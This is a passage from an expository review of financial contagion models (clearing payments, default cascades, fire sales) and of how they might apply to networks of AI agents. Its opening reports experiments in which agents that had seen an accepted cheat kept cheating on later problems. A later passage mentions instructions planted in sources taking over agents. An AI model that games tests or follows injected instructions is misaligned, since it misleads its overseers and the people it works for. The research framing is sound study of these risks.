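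Xie and colleagues also report that errors become harder to correct over time. But their measure counts the rounds of faulty work a team produces before someone intervenes, so it rises with any delay, even if the correction is no harder.

Vaid's results suggest that whether cheating persists depends on what an agent carries over from earlier work. After agents had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation with no cheat visible, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, barely above the 32% baseline. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of a bad habit, provided that the shared record does not reintroduce it.

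### Responses in deployed systems

These experiments leave little doubt that other agents' behaviour can change what an agent does, but an analyst could not reuse a response function from any of them. In the two studies that used Mistral 7B, the model usually shared the gun post after one of three contacts had, but accepted a temperature of 45°C only after nearly all of its ten peers had. The response depends on the model, the prompt and the particular post, claim or method, so an operator would have to measure it for each combination that matters.

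None of the experiments involved agents doing real work for different owners. The network links were fixed, and the agents in each network were usually copies of a single model. The two studies that measured beliefs and sharing used small models that had to answer in one word and could not look anything up. An agent that can check a weather forecast might ignore its peers, or might trust them to have checked already. Responses may also change as agents learn from earlier incidents.

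The best public records of agents outside the laboratory come from Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents post. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that these agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and that no lasting leaders or consensus emerged. This seems to contradict the laboratory results, but the agents on Moltbook were not asked directly what their contacts believed, and they may have read few of one another's posts closely.

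Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, estimated a response function by tracking phrases of two to five words among 90,704 Moltbook agents. They concluded that each further exposure to a phrase raised the chance of adopting it by less than the one before. But if exposure is a simple count, their fitted coefficients suggest that these increases grow before they shrink. The chance of adoption is about 1% after one exposure, 3% after five, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty. A second analysis in the same study associated each extra exposure with a 47% lower rate of adoption.

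Records of this kind cannot show whether one agent influenced another, because agents that run on the same model may use the same phrase without having read it anywhere. The operator of such a site could test for influence by randomly varying how many of their contacts' posts agents see.

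## How one bank's default brings down others

A bank's accounts show how much it can lose before it defaults, so economists can calculate which other banks one default will bring down and who will bear the loss. Making the same predictions about AI agents requires experiments.

### What a bank has and what it owes

A bank's outside assets are its loans to borrowers other than banks, such as mortgages and company loans. It also has claims on other banks, which are the money it has lent them. Its debts are what it owes to depositors and other banks. Its capital is what would remain for shareholders after it had paid every debt, and serves as its buffer.

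Suppose a bank has 80 in outside assets such as mortgages, 20 in claims on other banks and 96 in debts, which leaves it with capital of 4. If its mortgages lose 5 in value, its assets fall to 95 and it is insolvent. It also becomes insolvent if another bank that owes it 5 pays nothing, and in that case the failure has passed along a link from debtor to creditor.

### Finding out who can pay

Debts between banks often run in circles, so what A can pay may depend on C, which depends on B, which depends on A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this by working out all the payments at once. In their model, a bank that can cover its debts pays them in full. A bank that cannot hands over everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each of them, and its shareholders get nothing. The total that bank i pays is therefore

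p_i = min(L_i, e_i + Σ_j π_ji p_j)

where L_i is the bank's total debt, e_i is its outside assets, and π_ji is the share of bank j's debt that it owes to bank i. The sum is what bank i receives from other banks. A clearing vector is a list of payments that satisfies this equation for every bank at the same time. It is a fixed point, because putting the list into the right-hand side gives the same list back.

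Suppose A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 5. Their outside assets are 6, 3 and 5, and all three can pay. Then A's outside assets fall to zero. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm finds the new payments as follows:

1. Assume that everyone pays in full. A receives 5 from C and has nothing else, so it cannot pay the 10 that it owes. B would have 13 and C would have 15, which is enough for both.
2. Let A pay the 5 that it has. B now has only 3 + 5 = 8, so it defaults too.
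3. Let A pay 5 and B pay 8. C has 5 + 8 = 13 and owes 5. Nobody new defaults, so the calculation stops.

| Bank | Owes | Pays before the shock | Capital before | Pays after the shock | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The rounds also separate banks that would have defaulted even if everyone else had paid, like A, from those that defaulted only because another bank did, like B. In larger systems, defaulting banks may owe money to one another, so each round involves solving a set of linear equations for their payments. Every round except the last adds at least one defaulting bank, so there can be at most one more round than there are banks.

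### When there is only one answer

A clearing vector always exists because a bank that receives more never pays out less. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) explains that the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a solution under this condition. If an analyst starts with full payments and applies the equation repeatedly, the payments can only fall, and they settle at the greatest solution. The same procedure gives the smallest solution if the analyst starts with zero payments, since the payments can then only rise.

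The two can differ. If two banks owe each other 10 and have no outside assets, both could pay 10, both could pay 6, or both could pay nothing. Eisenberg and Noe found a condition that rules this out. *Optimal Clearing Payments in a Financial Contagion Model* (2021) states it simply as requiring every bank to have outside assets or a direct or indirect creditor that has them. A, B and C all meet this condition, since each is a direct or indirect creditor of the others and two of them still have outside assets.

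The reason is clearest if we count outside depositors as one more node, which owes nothing. Suppose that in a second solution some banks pay less than in the greatest solution.

Payments between nodes cancel out, so total capital equals total outside assets in both solutions. No node has more capital in the lower solution, so each must have the same capital in both. If a node pays less in the lower solution, its creditors receive less but have the same capital, so they must also pay less, and so must their creditors. A node pays less than it owes only when it has no capital, so all of these nodes have zero capital. But they owe money only to one another, so together they keep at least the value of their outside assets as capital. Those assets must therefore be worth zero, which the condition forbids.

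The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Optimal Clearing Payments in a Financial Contagion Model* gives a necessary and sufficient condition that can be checked without knowing how each bank divides its payments among its creditors.

### Losses that only move

In the example, A's outside assets fell by 6. A's shareholders lost 1, B's lost 3 and C's lost 2, a total of 6. For any shock in Eisenberg and Noe's model, the cascade changes who bears the loss but doesn't add to it, because total capital, with depositors included as before, always equals total outside assets.

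Adding up unpaid debts would count part of the loss twice. A failed to pay 5 and B failed to pay 2, a total of 7, but the 2 that B failed to pay is part of the loss it suffered from A.

A cascade of this kind also weakens as it travels. A's capital absorbed 1 of the 6 and B's absorbed 3 of the remaining 5, so only 2 reached C. Large losses far from the original shock therefore require a large shock or banks with very little capital.

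### Bankruptcy costs

Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, changed this by making default itself expensive. In their model, a failing bank recovers only a fraction α of its outside assets and a fraction β of what other banks pay it, so it pays its creditors

α e_i + β Σ_j π_ji p_j

The rest is lost. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* (2025) attributes such losses to legal proceedings, selling productive assets early, fire sales (hurried sales at low prices) and inefficient renegotiation with counterparties.

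Suppose α and β are both one half. When A's outside assets fall to zero, A has 5 but can pay only 2.5. B then has 5.5 and pays 2.75. C still pays its own debt but has only 2.75 of capital left. The three banks' total capital falls from 14 to 2.75, a loss of 11.25 from a shock of 6.

Much smaller shocks can do almost as much damage. A has capital of 1, so it can lose 1 and still just be able to pay. If its outside assets fall by 1.1, it is short by 0.1 and defaults, which destroys half of its remaining assets. It then pays 4.95 instead of 10, and B defaults too. The initial loss of 1.1 ends up reducing total capital by about 10, from 14 to about 4.

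Recovering only half is a harsh assumption. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) cites James's estimates that bankruptcy costs banks about 10% of their total assets. At that rate, the shock of 1.1 would still push A into default, but B would survive and the total loss would be about 2.1. Bankruptcy costs always make a cascade worse than the original shock, but how much worse depends heavily on their size.

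Default costs can also produce several clearing vectors even when Eisenberg and Noe's condition holds. Suppose two banks each have outside assets of 3 and owe each other 10, and a failing bank again recovers half the value of its assets. If both pay in full, each has 13, which covers its debt of 10. If both default, each receives 3 from the other, has 6 in total, loses half of that and pays out the remaining 3, so these payments are also consistent with each other. The banks' outside assets are the same in both outcomes.

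Rogers and Veraart showed that a greatest clearing vector still exists, and that it can be found by letting banks fail in succession until only solvent ones remain. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* uses this most favourable solution to value banks. A regulator who wants to know the worst case also needs the smallest clearing vector, and *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for finding it, even with default costs.

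Solvent banks may also have a reason to rescue failing ones. In the first example with half recovery, B ends up with nothing and C with 2.75. If B gave A 1 and C gave A 4, A could pay its debt in full. B would then have capital of 2 and C would have 6, so both would gain. Without bankruptcy costs, B and C together would gain nothing from the rescue, because their combined capital would be 8 with or without it.

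### Which banks one default can topple

The clearing model requires a list of who owes what to whom, which regulators often lack. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, instead studied large random networks of banks. They began with the simplifying assumptions that each bank lends the same amount to each of its debtor banks and that a creditor recovers nothing from a debtor that defaults. They defended the second assumption by arguing that nobody knows just after a default how much money will come back or when, so the creditor's own lenders are likely to assume the worst.

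Let A be a bank's total claims on other banks, K its capital and j the number of banks that owe it money. One default costs the bank A/j, so a single default can topple it if

A/j > K

Gai and Kapadia call a bank vulnerable if the default of one debtor is enough to make it fail. The bank in the earlier example, with claims of 20 and capital of 4, is vulnerable if it has four debtors, because each owes it 5. With five debtors, each owes it 4, so one default uses up its capital exactly. With eight, each owes it 2.5, so it survives the first default and fails at the second.

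For a default to spread widely in a large network, the banks that it topples must themselves owe money to other vulnerable banks. Let p_jk be the fraction of banks with j debtors and k creditors, and v_j the probability that a bank with j debtors is vulnerable. Let z be the mean number of debtors, which is also the mean number of creditors because every debt has one of each. A large cascade can then start from one bank if

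Σ j k v_j p_jk > z

where the sum covers every combination of j and k. This is the percolation condition for one-way links with only the vulnerable banks counted, and *Network models of financial systemic risk* treats the model as equivalent to Watts's on directed links.

A bank with an extra debtor is exposed to one more possible default, but each of its claims is smaller. Large cascades are therefore possible only within a range of mean degrees, as in Watts's model. The table applies the condition to very large networks with Poisson degrees, in which every bank has total assets of 100, including claims of 20 on other banks.

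| Capital | Banks that one default can topple | Mean number of debtors at which a large cascade can start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Those with six debtors or fewer | 1.0 to 9.1 |
| 4 | Those with four or fewer | 1.0 to 5.8 |
| 5 | Those with three or fewer | 1.1 to 3.9 |

A recession that reduced every bank's capital from 4 to 3 could make the system much more dangerous without causing any bank to fail. A network in which banks have a mean of eight debtors would move into the dangerous range.

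### Rare and nearly total

In their 2008 draft, Gai and Kapadia simulated networks of 1,000 banks with Poisson degrees. Each bank had 80% of its assets outside the banking system and 20% in claims on other banks. Its capital was 4% of its assets, a figure taken from the 2005 accounts of large international institutions. They generated 1,000 networks for each mean degree. In each network, they wiped out all the outside assets of one randomly chosen bank, as a huge fraud might, and followed the defaults until they stopped. They counted an episode as contagion only if more than 5% of banks failed.

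Contagion was most frequent when banks had an average of three to four debtors. At that level, about 80% of initial failures caused it. When the average was above eight, contagion never occurred more than five times in 1,000 trials, but whenever it did, every bank in the network failed.

The condition for very large networks gives an upper limit of 5.8, so these last cascades should not have happened. The difference probably has two causes. First, in a network of only 1,000 banks, two early failures sometimes share a creditor that could have survived either one alone. Second, banks with exactly five debtors are on the borderline, and counting them as vulnerable would raise the limit to about 7.5.

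Cascades are rare in well-connected networks because the first default usually brings down no other bank. When banks have eight debtors on average, only about 4% of links lead to a bank that a single default can bring down, so a failed bank with eight creditors causes about 0.3 further defaults on average.

The few cascades that do spread bring down the whole system because of the ratio between capital and claims. A bank with capital of 4 and claims of 20 fails once more than a fifth of its debtors have defaulted. When banks have many debtors, the share that has defaulted is similar for all of them, so once roughly a fifth of the system has failed, almost every remaining bank fails too. Spreading loans widely protects a bank against the failure of one debtor but not against the failure of a fifth of all banks.

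Gai and Kapadia call such a system robust yet fragile, though here the shocks were all the same size, and the outcome depended on which bank failed and who had lent to it. A record without contagion is therefore weak evidence of safety. If one in 200 bank failures spreads, 100 separate failures still have about a 61% chance of causing no contagion. In the 2010 version, they thought observers should not have treated the financial system's ability to withstand fairly large shocks before 2007 as a guide to the future.

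The model also holds the network fixed during a cascade, on the grounds that a crisis moves too fast for banks to change their behaviour. It therefore leaves out lenders who see trouble coming and withdraw their money early.

### Changing the assumptions

Gai and Kapadia repeated the simulation without assuming that creditors recover nothing. When a bank failed, its creditor banks lost the amount by which its losses exceeded its capital. They also lost half of the rest of what it owed them, as bankruptcy costs. Contagion became less likely because fewer banks were vulnerable, but the general pattern remained.

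Unequal loans would make contagion more likely. A bank with claims of 20 spread evenly over ten debtors is safe from any one default, but if one debtor owes it 5, that default alone can bring it down. In *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks*, Amini, Cont and Minca extended the theory to debts of any size by looking for "contagious links", where the debtor's default alone would make the creditor insolvent. They found that the banks whose default would add most to instability have many links and a large fraction of contagious ones. To find contagious links, an analyst has to compare each claim with the creditor's capital, because counting links doesn't show which ones are contagious.

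Real banks also differ greatly in size and in number of links, as *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) points out. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) added these differences to the model. It found that in highly connected networks, giving more capital to a few of the biggest banks greatly reduced the chance of contagion, while giving it to the banks with the most links had little effect.

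Better-connected banks need to withstand more defaults, but the number can grow much more slowly than their connections. For one set of simulated networks, *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks* (2016) calculated how many defaults each bank had to withstand to contain the damage if 1% of banks failed at the start. That number grew roughly as the square root of the bank's expected number of debtors, so a bank with 100 times as many debtors needed to withstand only about ten times as many defaults.

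Banks can also harm each other without any debt between them. When a bank fails, someone has to sell its outside assets, which lowers their price and so reduces the value of similar assets at every other bank. Gai and Kapadia set the price at

q = e^(−ax)

where x is the fraction of the system's outside assets that failed banks have put up for sale. They chose the constant a so that selling a tenth of the assets would lower the price by 10%. This widened the range of networks in which contagion could occur and made it more extensive. They noted that the model probably understates the effect, because prices usually start to fall before any bank has defaulted.

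They concluded that these sales did not drastically change their main results, partly because cascades were already so large. But their figures imply that falling prices could complete a cascade without any further losses on loans between banks. A bank with outside assets of 80 and capital of 4 loses all its capital when the price falls by 5%, which happens once failed banks have sold about 4.9% of the system's outside assets. So after about 49 of the 1,000 banks had failed, the fall in price alone would make all the others insolvent, including any that had never lent to another bank. The cascade would by then have caused a common shock, and dividing loans among more debtors would not protect any bank from it.

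## Whether more connections make a network safer

In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, spreading loans over more debtors protected a bank against the failure of any one of them, but the rare cascades in well-connected systems brought down every bank. Haldane (2009) tried to explain both effects together in *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of financial stability seven months after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

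Haldane argued that, up to a point, links spread a loss so that nobody suffers much, and the system works as a "mutual insurance device". Beyond that point, the same links carry losses that the receiving banks cannot absorb, and the system becomes a "mutual incendiary device". This is what "robust yet fragile" means in finance. He thought it explained why the system coped with wars, oil-price shocks and the dotcom crash between 1997 and 2007, then came close to collapse over American subprime mortgages, a fairly modest shock by global standards. Links had multiplied, with cross-border assets and liabilities across 18 countries growing about 14-fold between 1985 and 2005.

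Haldane also noted that finance has hubs whose failure does unusual damage, which is the network sense of the phrase. He relied on analogies with rainforests and epidemics, so he could not say where the tipping point lay.

### Sharing a small loss

Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, modelled four regions whose banks do not know in advance how many depositors will want their money early. A bank can hold a short asset, which keeps its value, or a long asset, which earns more if the bank waits but loses value if liquidated early. Early withdrawals are high in two regions whenever they are low in the other two. Banks therefore hold deposits in other regions and draw on them when their own customers want cash.

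This arrangement moves cash around but cannot create it. If total withdrawals exceed all the short assets, every bank tries to draw on its deposits elsewhere before liquidating its long assets, and these claims cancel out. Some bank then has to liquidate long assets at a loss. If every region has deposits in every other, each liquidates a little and the crisis stops. If the regions form a ring, with deposits in only one neighbour, the first neighbour takes the whole loss, and it may fail too and pass a loss on to the next.

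In Allen and Gale's model, adding links could make a network safer or less safe. The same shock caused contagion in the ring but not in the complete network. Four regions linked only in pairs could also be safer than the ring, because a crisis could not spread beyond the pair where it began.

### When the loss is too large to share

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, examined what happens as the shock grows. They extended the clearing model so that each bank must pay its senior creditors, such as depositors, staff and the tax office, before it pays other banks. In normal times a bank's investments return *a* and its senior debts are *v*, which leaves *a* − *v* to spare. Every bank owes other banks a total of *y* and is owed the same total by them. The shock reduces one bank's return by ε.

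Suppose five banks each have *a* = 10, *v* = 9 and *y* = 20, which leaves each with 1 to spare. In the ring, each bank owes the full 20 to one other bank. In the complete network, each owes 5 to each of the other four. In a weakly connected network, the banks form groups with very small claims on one another. The simplest version has a pair and a trio with no links between them.

| Network | Defaults, shock of 4.5 | Senior creditors lose | Defaults, shock of 7 | Senior creditors lose |
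|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Pair and trio, shock in the pair | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

After the smaller shock, the affected bank can pay other banks only 16.5 of the 20 it owes. In the complete network, each of its four creditors loses about 0.9 and can cover that with the 1 it has to spare. In the ring, one creditor loses the whole 3.5. It absorbs 1 and passes on 2.5. The next bank passes on 1.5, and the one after that passes on 0.5, which the last bank can absorb.

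After the larger shock, the affected bank is 6 short. Each creditor in the complete network loses at least 1.5, so all of them default. The trio survives because none of its banks has lent to the pair.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, provided debts between banks are large enough, the switch comes at

ε* = n(*a* − *v*)

where n is the number of banks. This is all the spare cash in the system, which is 5 in the example. Below it, the complete network is the safest of all those in which every bank has the same total debts and claims, and the ring is the most fragile. Above it, the two are equally fragile, and a sufficiently weakly connected network is safer than either.

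This happens because the model absorbs losses through the other banks' spare cash and through the money owed to the failing bank's senior creditors. The complete network uses all of the spare cash, while a weakly connected network makes the senior creditors bear more of the loss because little of it can spread to other banks. "Safer" here means fewer defaults, each of which destroys a long-term investment. A network that is safer in this sense can leave depositors worse off. After the shock of 7, senior creditors lose 5 in the pair but only 2 in the complete network.

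If several banks suffer the same shock at once, the critical size for each is ε* divided by the number of banks affected. If two of the five banks are hit, the critical size falls from 5 to 2.5. A recession could therefore push a densely connected system past its tipping point even if no single bank had an exceptional loss.

Sharing losses more evenly does not always help, even below the threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues gave an example in which a failing bank has two creditors and an equal split leaves both just short of solvency. If slightly more of the loss goes to one of them, the other survives.

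### How many partners, and how much they hold

A bank can become "more connected" by dividing the same loans among more borrowers or by lending more. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, call the first diversification and the second integration. In their model, organisations own shares in one another. If an organisation's value falls below a fixed threshold, it fails and immediately loses more value. Diversification is the number of other organisations that hold a stake in each organisation, and integration is the total fraction of it that they hold.

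A wide cascade needs a first failure, partners exposed enough to fail in turn, and a network connected enough for failures to spread. More diversification connects the network but makes each partner less exposed to any one failure. More integration makes partners more exposed, but it makes an organisation less dependent on its own investments, which makes a first failure less likely. The danger of a wide cascade is greatest at middle levels of both diversification and integration.

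In a 2012 draft, Elliott and colleagues simulated 100 organisations, each with one asset of its own and half-owned by the others. An organisation that lost more than 7% of its starting value failed and became worthless. They wiped out one asset and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With an average of three partners or fewer, under 20% of organisations failed, because the network was split into disconnected groups. Large cascades occurred with roughly five to fifteen partners, and became smaller as the number rose further.

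The decline has the same cause as in Gai and Kapadia's model. An organisation with five equal partners loses 10% of its assets when one of them collapses, which is enough to make it fail. With twenty equal partners, it fails only if three of them collapse.

Raising integration from 10% to 50% made cascades larger throughout, but at very high levels of integration, first failures became less common. If others hold 90% of every organisation, its own asset accounts for only about a tenth of what it has, and it may survive losing that entire asset. Elliott and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with a core of large organisations surrounded by small ones. The failure of a small organisation caused widespread damage only if the core organisations were moderately integrated with one another.

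Other studies support the distinction. The survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) describes simulations by Nier and colleagues in which adding links while keeping total lending fixed sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the number of defaults. Increasing the share of banks' assets lent to other banks raised the number of defaults until the effect levelled off. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that increasing every debt between banks by the same factor makes their system more fragile, however the banks are connected. The case for more connections therefore supports spreading existing exposures much more than adding new ones.

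### How much default cascades can add

All of these models assume a shock without estimating how likely it is to be large enough to start a cascade. In *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2015) compared a banking system with a hypothetical copy that had the same capital at each bank but no links between banks, to find how much the links increased expected losses.

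Let δ_i be the probability that bank i defaults because of its own losses outside the banking system, and c_i its outside assets. Let β⁺ be the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. Without bankruptcy costs, the links increase expected losses by a proportion of at most

Σ δ_i c_i / [(1 − β⁺) Σ c_i]

Glasserman and Young estimated that 90 large European banks each owed between 2% and 43% of their debts to other banks, with a median of about 12%. If each bank has a 1% chance of defaulting directly, the links between banks add at most 0.01/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.8%, to expected losses.

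The bound is low for two reasons. First, a bank passes on no losses until its own capital is gone, which is rare. Second, at most 43% of any shortfall then reaches other banks, at most 43% of what those banks cannot pay reaches others, and so on. The measure of losses also counts a loss again each time it causes a bank to miss a payment, so it tends to exaggerate the effect of the links.

In an example from their survey, the chance that losses cause further failures falls quickly along a chain of debts. Mortgage company A has capital of 5 and assets of 100. It owes money to bank B, which also has capital of 5, and B owes a third of its debts to bank C, which has capital of 1. A fails if it loses 5, B also fails if A loses 10, and C also fails if A loses 13. If A has a 1% chance of failing, under their assumptions the chance that its losses cause B to fail is below 0.01%, and the chance that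 they cause both B and C to fail is below 0.001%.

In a 2013 draft, Glasserman and Young also showed that if all banks hold equal outside assets, any group of banks is at least as likely to fail from separate direct losses as from contagion that starts at one other bank, however the banks are linked. They noted that contagion through unpaid debts alone had also been hard to produce in simulations based on interbank lending.

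This is a strong case against treating default cascades as the usual cause of banking crises, but it concerns averages. A small addition to average losses is compatible with the rare, nearly total collapses that Gai and Kapadia found. Several of the results also assume that extreme losses are very unlikely. If large losses follow a power law, one enormous loss can be more likely than several moderate, independent ones, although Glasserman and Young showed that several moderate losses can again be more likely when banks' losses tend to occur together.

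Real banks also differ widely, and contagion is more likely when the first bank to fail is large, has little capital for its size and owes much of its debt to other banks. In a study of Dutch banks, cited in the survey, the most interconnected banks had, on average, only a third to a half of the capital buffer of the rest.

Bankruptcy costs also weaken the bound. If each euro of shortfall causes another euro of losses, the limit in the European example rises from 1.8% to about 7%, and once the extra loss exceeds about €1.33 per euro of shortfall, the formula gives no limit. Glasserman and Young concluded that bankruptcy costs must be quite large to matter much, but they assumed that these costs grow in proportion to the shortfall. Among the 25 largest banks in an American sample covering 1986 to 2007, the median legal and administrative cost of failure was 5.7% of assets. For a bank short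 by only 1% of its assets, such a cost would be nearly six times the shortfall.

Glasserman and Young disagree with Acemoglu and colleagues partly over who gets paid first. Glasserman and Young treat depositors and banks as equal creditors, so depositors share every loss from the start. Acemoglu and colleagues rank other banks last, which concentrates losses inside the banking system. Glasserman and Young object that both banks and outsiders hold bank debt and deposits, so seniority does not follow neatly from the type of lender. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a model without senior outside claims implicitly limits the size of the shock, and so limits contagion. Which model fits better depends on a country's bankruptcy rules and on who holds which debts.

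### Losses without a default

The crisis of 2007 and 2008 suggests that much of the damage spread through routes other than direct exposure. Before Lehman's bankruptcy, traders believed it was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. Haldane reported that net payouts on swaps covering Lehman's own default came to only about $5 billion. Lehman's failure did force the closure of the Reserve Primary Fund, which held its debt. Investors then pulled money out of similar funds, including some with no direct exposure to Lehman, and lenders generally became reluctant to lend.

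The insurer AIG came closest to starting a cascade of defaults. It had sold banks guarantees on pools of assets that included subprime mortgages. Losses on many of the pools had not reached the level at which AIG had to pay. But the guarantees became more valuable as the mortgages deteriorated, so the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. The US government then paid what AIG owed. Nobody can tell how far defaults would have spread without the rescue, and such rescues may make default cascades look rarer than they would otherwise be.

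Glasserman and Young's 2013 draft cites an estimate by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, of banks' losses linked to their trading partners becoming less creditworthy. About two-thirds of these losses came from marking down contracts and one-third from actual defaults. This is good evidence that models counting only unpaid debts miss a lot of the losses. But it doesn't measure the damage from forced sales, since contracts also lose value when people merely become more worried about a borrower.

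A clearer example of forced selling occurred in August 2007, when many hedge funds that traded shares by computer suffered large losses over a few days. According to Glasserman and Young's survey, some funds had probably lost money on mortgage investments and needed cash quickly, so they sold American shares, which were the easiest to sell. The losses spread to other funds with similar holdings and strategies, some of which closed, even though no fund had failed to pay another.

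### A fire sale, step by step

Suppose funds A and B have no dealings with each other. Each has assets of 100, debts of 90 and capital of 10, and their lenders require capital to stay at or above 10% of assets. B's assets are all in one kind of bond. A has 98 in the same bond and 2 in a loan.

1. A's loan becomes worthless. Its assets fall to 98 and its capital to 8.
2. With capital of 8, A may hold assets of only 80. It sells 18 of bonds and uses the money to repay debt.
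3. The sale pushes the bond's price down by, say, 2%. B's bonds are now worth 98 and its capital is 8, so B must also sell about 18. A loses another 1.6 on the bonds it kept and must sell again.
4. These sales push the price down further, and the process repeats.

The losses in the second round total 3.6, which is 1.8 times the first loss of 2, so the spiral initially grows, much like a cascade with a branching ratio above one. This growth depends heavily on borrowing. If lenders required capital of 20% and each fund had debts of only 80, A would have to sell 8 instead of 18. With the same sensitivity of price to sales, the second-round losses would be about 1.7, less than the original loss, and the spiral would fade.

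*Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (2012) studies this process in a network that links banks to the assets they hold. It found that large cascades did not occur below a critical level of leverage (the ratio of a bank's assets to its capital), however the banks spread their investments. Above that level, large cascades occurred only within a range of diversification. Adding an asset makes a bank less dependent on its existing ones, but it also exposes the bank to forced sales by the new asset's other owners.

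Similar investments can also cancel the benefit of having many partners. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) gives an example in which adding partners stops a bank's default from spreading. When the banks' investments are correlated, a second bank defaults even with ten partners, because the shock that hit the first bank has weakened it too.

Haldane thought that something like this had happened before 2008. Banks reduced their individual risk by moving into new lines of business, but they all moved into the same ones, so the system as a whole became less varied.

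## Applying bank models to agents that share a model

Haldane worried that banks had become too similar in the years before 2008. Agents that run on the same language model are similar from the start, so models of bank failure may apply to them too. The table lists the parts of the bank models and their closest counterparts among agents.

| In a bank model | For agents that trade or pay | For agents that exchange information |
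|---|---|---|
| Debt | An unpaid bill, or a deposit in a shared fund | Reliance on another agent's answer |
| Default | A missed payment | A wrong answer, which may go unnoticed |
| Loss passed on | Divided among creditors | Copied in full to every reader |
| Capital | Money that can cover losses | No close counterpart |
| Shared asset | The same investments | The same language model |

### Where the comparison holds

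Bank models fit agents most closely when the agents handle money. *AgentBank* (2026) describes agents that buy data, computing services and each other's work, often paying from prepaid wallets. An agent that pays for each request this way owes its suppliers nothing. If its money runs out, they lose a customer but are not left with a bad debt.

*AgentBank* proposes replacing agents' separate wallets with a pool that keeps part of their money in reserve and can invest the rest. Agents would then have claims on the pool, much like bank deposits. Like the short assets in Allen and Gale's model, the reserve would cover sudden withdrawals but not losses on the investments.

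A service's spare capacity also works much like capital, except that it returns as soon as the extra traffic stops.

The comparison with banks fails when the links between agents carry information. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, defaults pass losses between banks without adding to them, a property that *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) calls "loss conservation". But an agent can send the same wrong answer to 1,000 others at no loss to itself, and each of them receives the full error.

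Spreading loans across more borrowers protects a bank against any one default, but an agent that reads ten sources instead of one may be worse off, because an instruction planted in any of them could take it over. If each source independently has a 2% chance of containing such an instruction, reading ten raises the agent's chance of encountering at least one from 2% to about 18%. Extra sources do help an agent that compares them and follows the majority, provided the sources do not share a fault.

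Wrong answers are also harder to notice than missed payments. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that a model can keep replying on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, and monitoring designed to detect outages will report it as healthy. An operator may therefore not know which agents have failed, whereas the clearing calculation shows which banks cannot pay.

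A shared model also differs from a shared asset. When one fund sells bonds, the price falls for every other holder, but an agent that misuses a language model doesn't make it work worse for everyone else, unless the extra traffic slows it down. The main danger of a shared model is therefore a common shock, though agents that trade can still cause fire sales if they hold the same investments.

### Why safeguards are not capital

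*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary work by Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve System, translates bank models in more detail. It starts from a standard formula for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the loan lost in a default, and the amount outstanding. For an agent, these three factors become the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm that remains after any repair, and the agent's reach, such as the number of accounts it can alter.

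Multiplying the three averages can understate the expected harm, because an attacker who takes over an agent may increase all three factors at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. All their numbers come from parameters they chose for illustration.

They find no counterpart to capital, for three reasons:

- Capital and financial losses are both measured in money, but no agreed exchange rate links a leaked customer record to a broken regulation or a service outage.
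- A bank can use the same capital against any loss, whereas an agent's safeguards each do a particular job. Time set aside for human review cannot be turned into a backup of a deleted database.
- Money can make good a financial loss, but no reserve can recall leaked data or undo an irrevocable payment.

The last reason is the strongest. Courts and insurers put prices on leaked data, and a company can hold money to pay compensation. That money would not stop a cascade the way a bank's capital can, because stolen passwords would still open other systems.

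Nagaraj and Lee conclude that owners must prevent irreversible actions, for example by never giving an agent permission to delete a production database. Their proof assumes that human review cannot stop such an action in time. They acknowledge that if reviewers can block some of these actions, review can partly replace prevention.

### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Suppose each of n agents has a loss with variance σ², and the losses of any two have correlation ρ. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n², gives the variance of the average loss:

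σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Number of agents | Variance of the average if ρ = 0 | Variance of the average if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.19σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.1009σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.00001σ² | 0.100009σ² |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, going from 1,000 agents to 100,000 reduces the variance of their average by less than 1%. Adding more agents can never bring that variance below 0.1σ², which is the variance of the average of ten independent agents that each have variance σ².

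Nagaraj and Lee proved a similar result for extreme losses. They use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In the simplest version of their model, a common shock costs every agent M with probability p. Each agent also has a loss of its own, which averages μ and is independent of the shock and of other agents' losses. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

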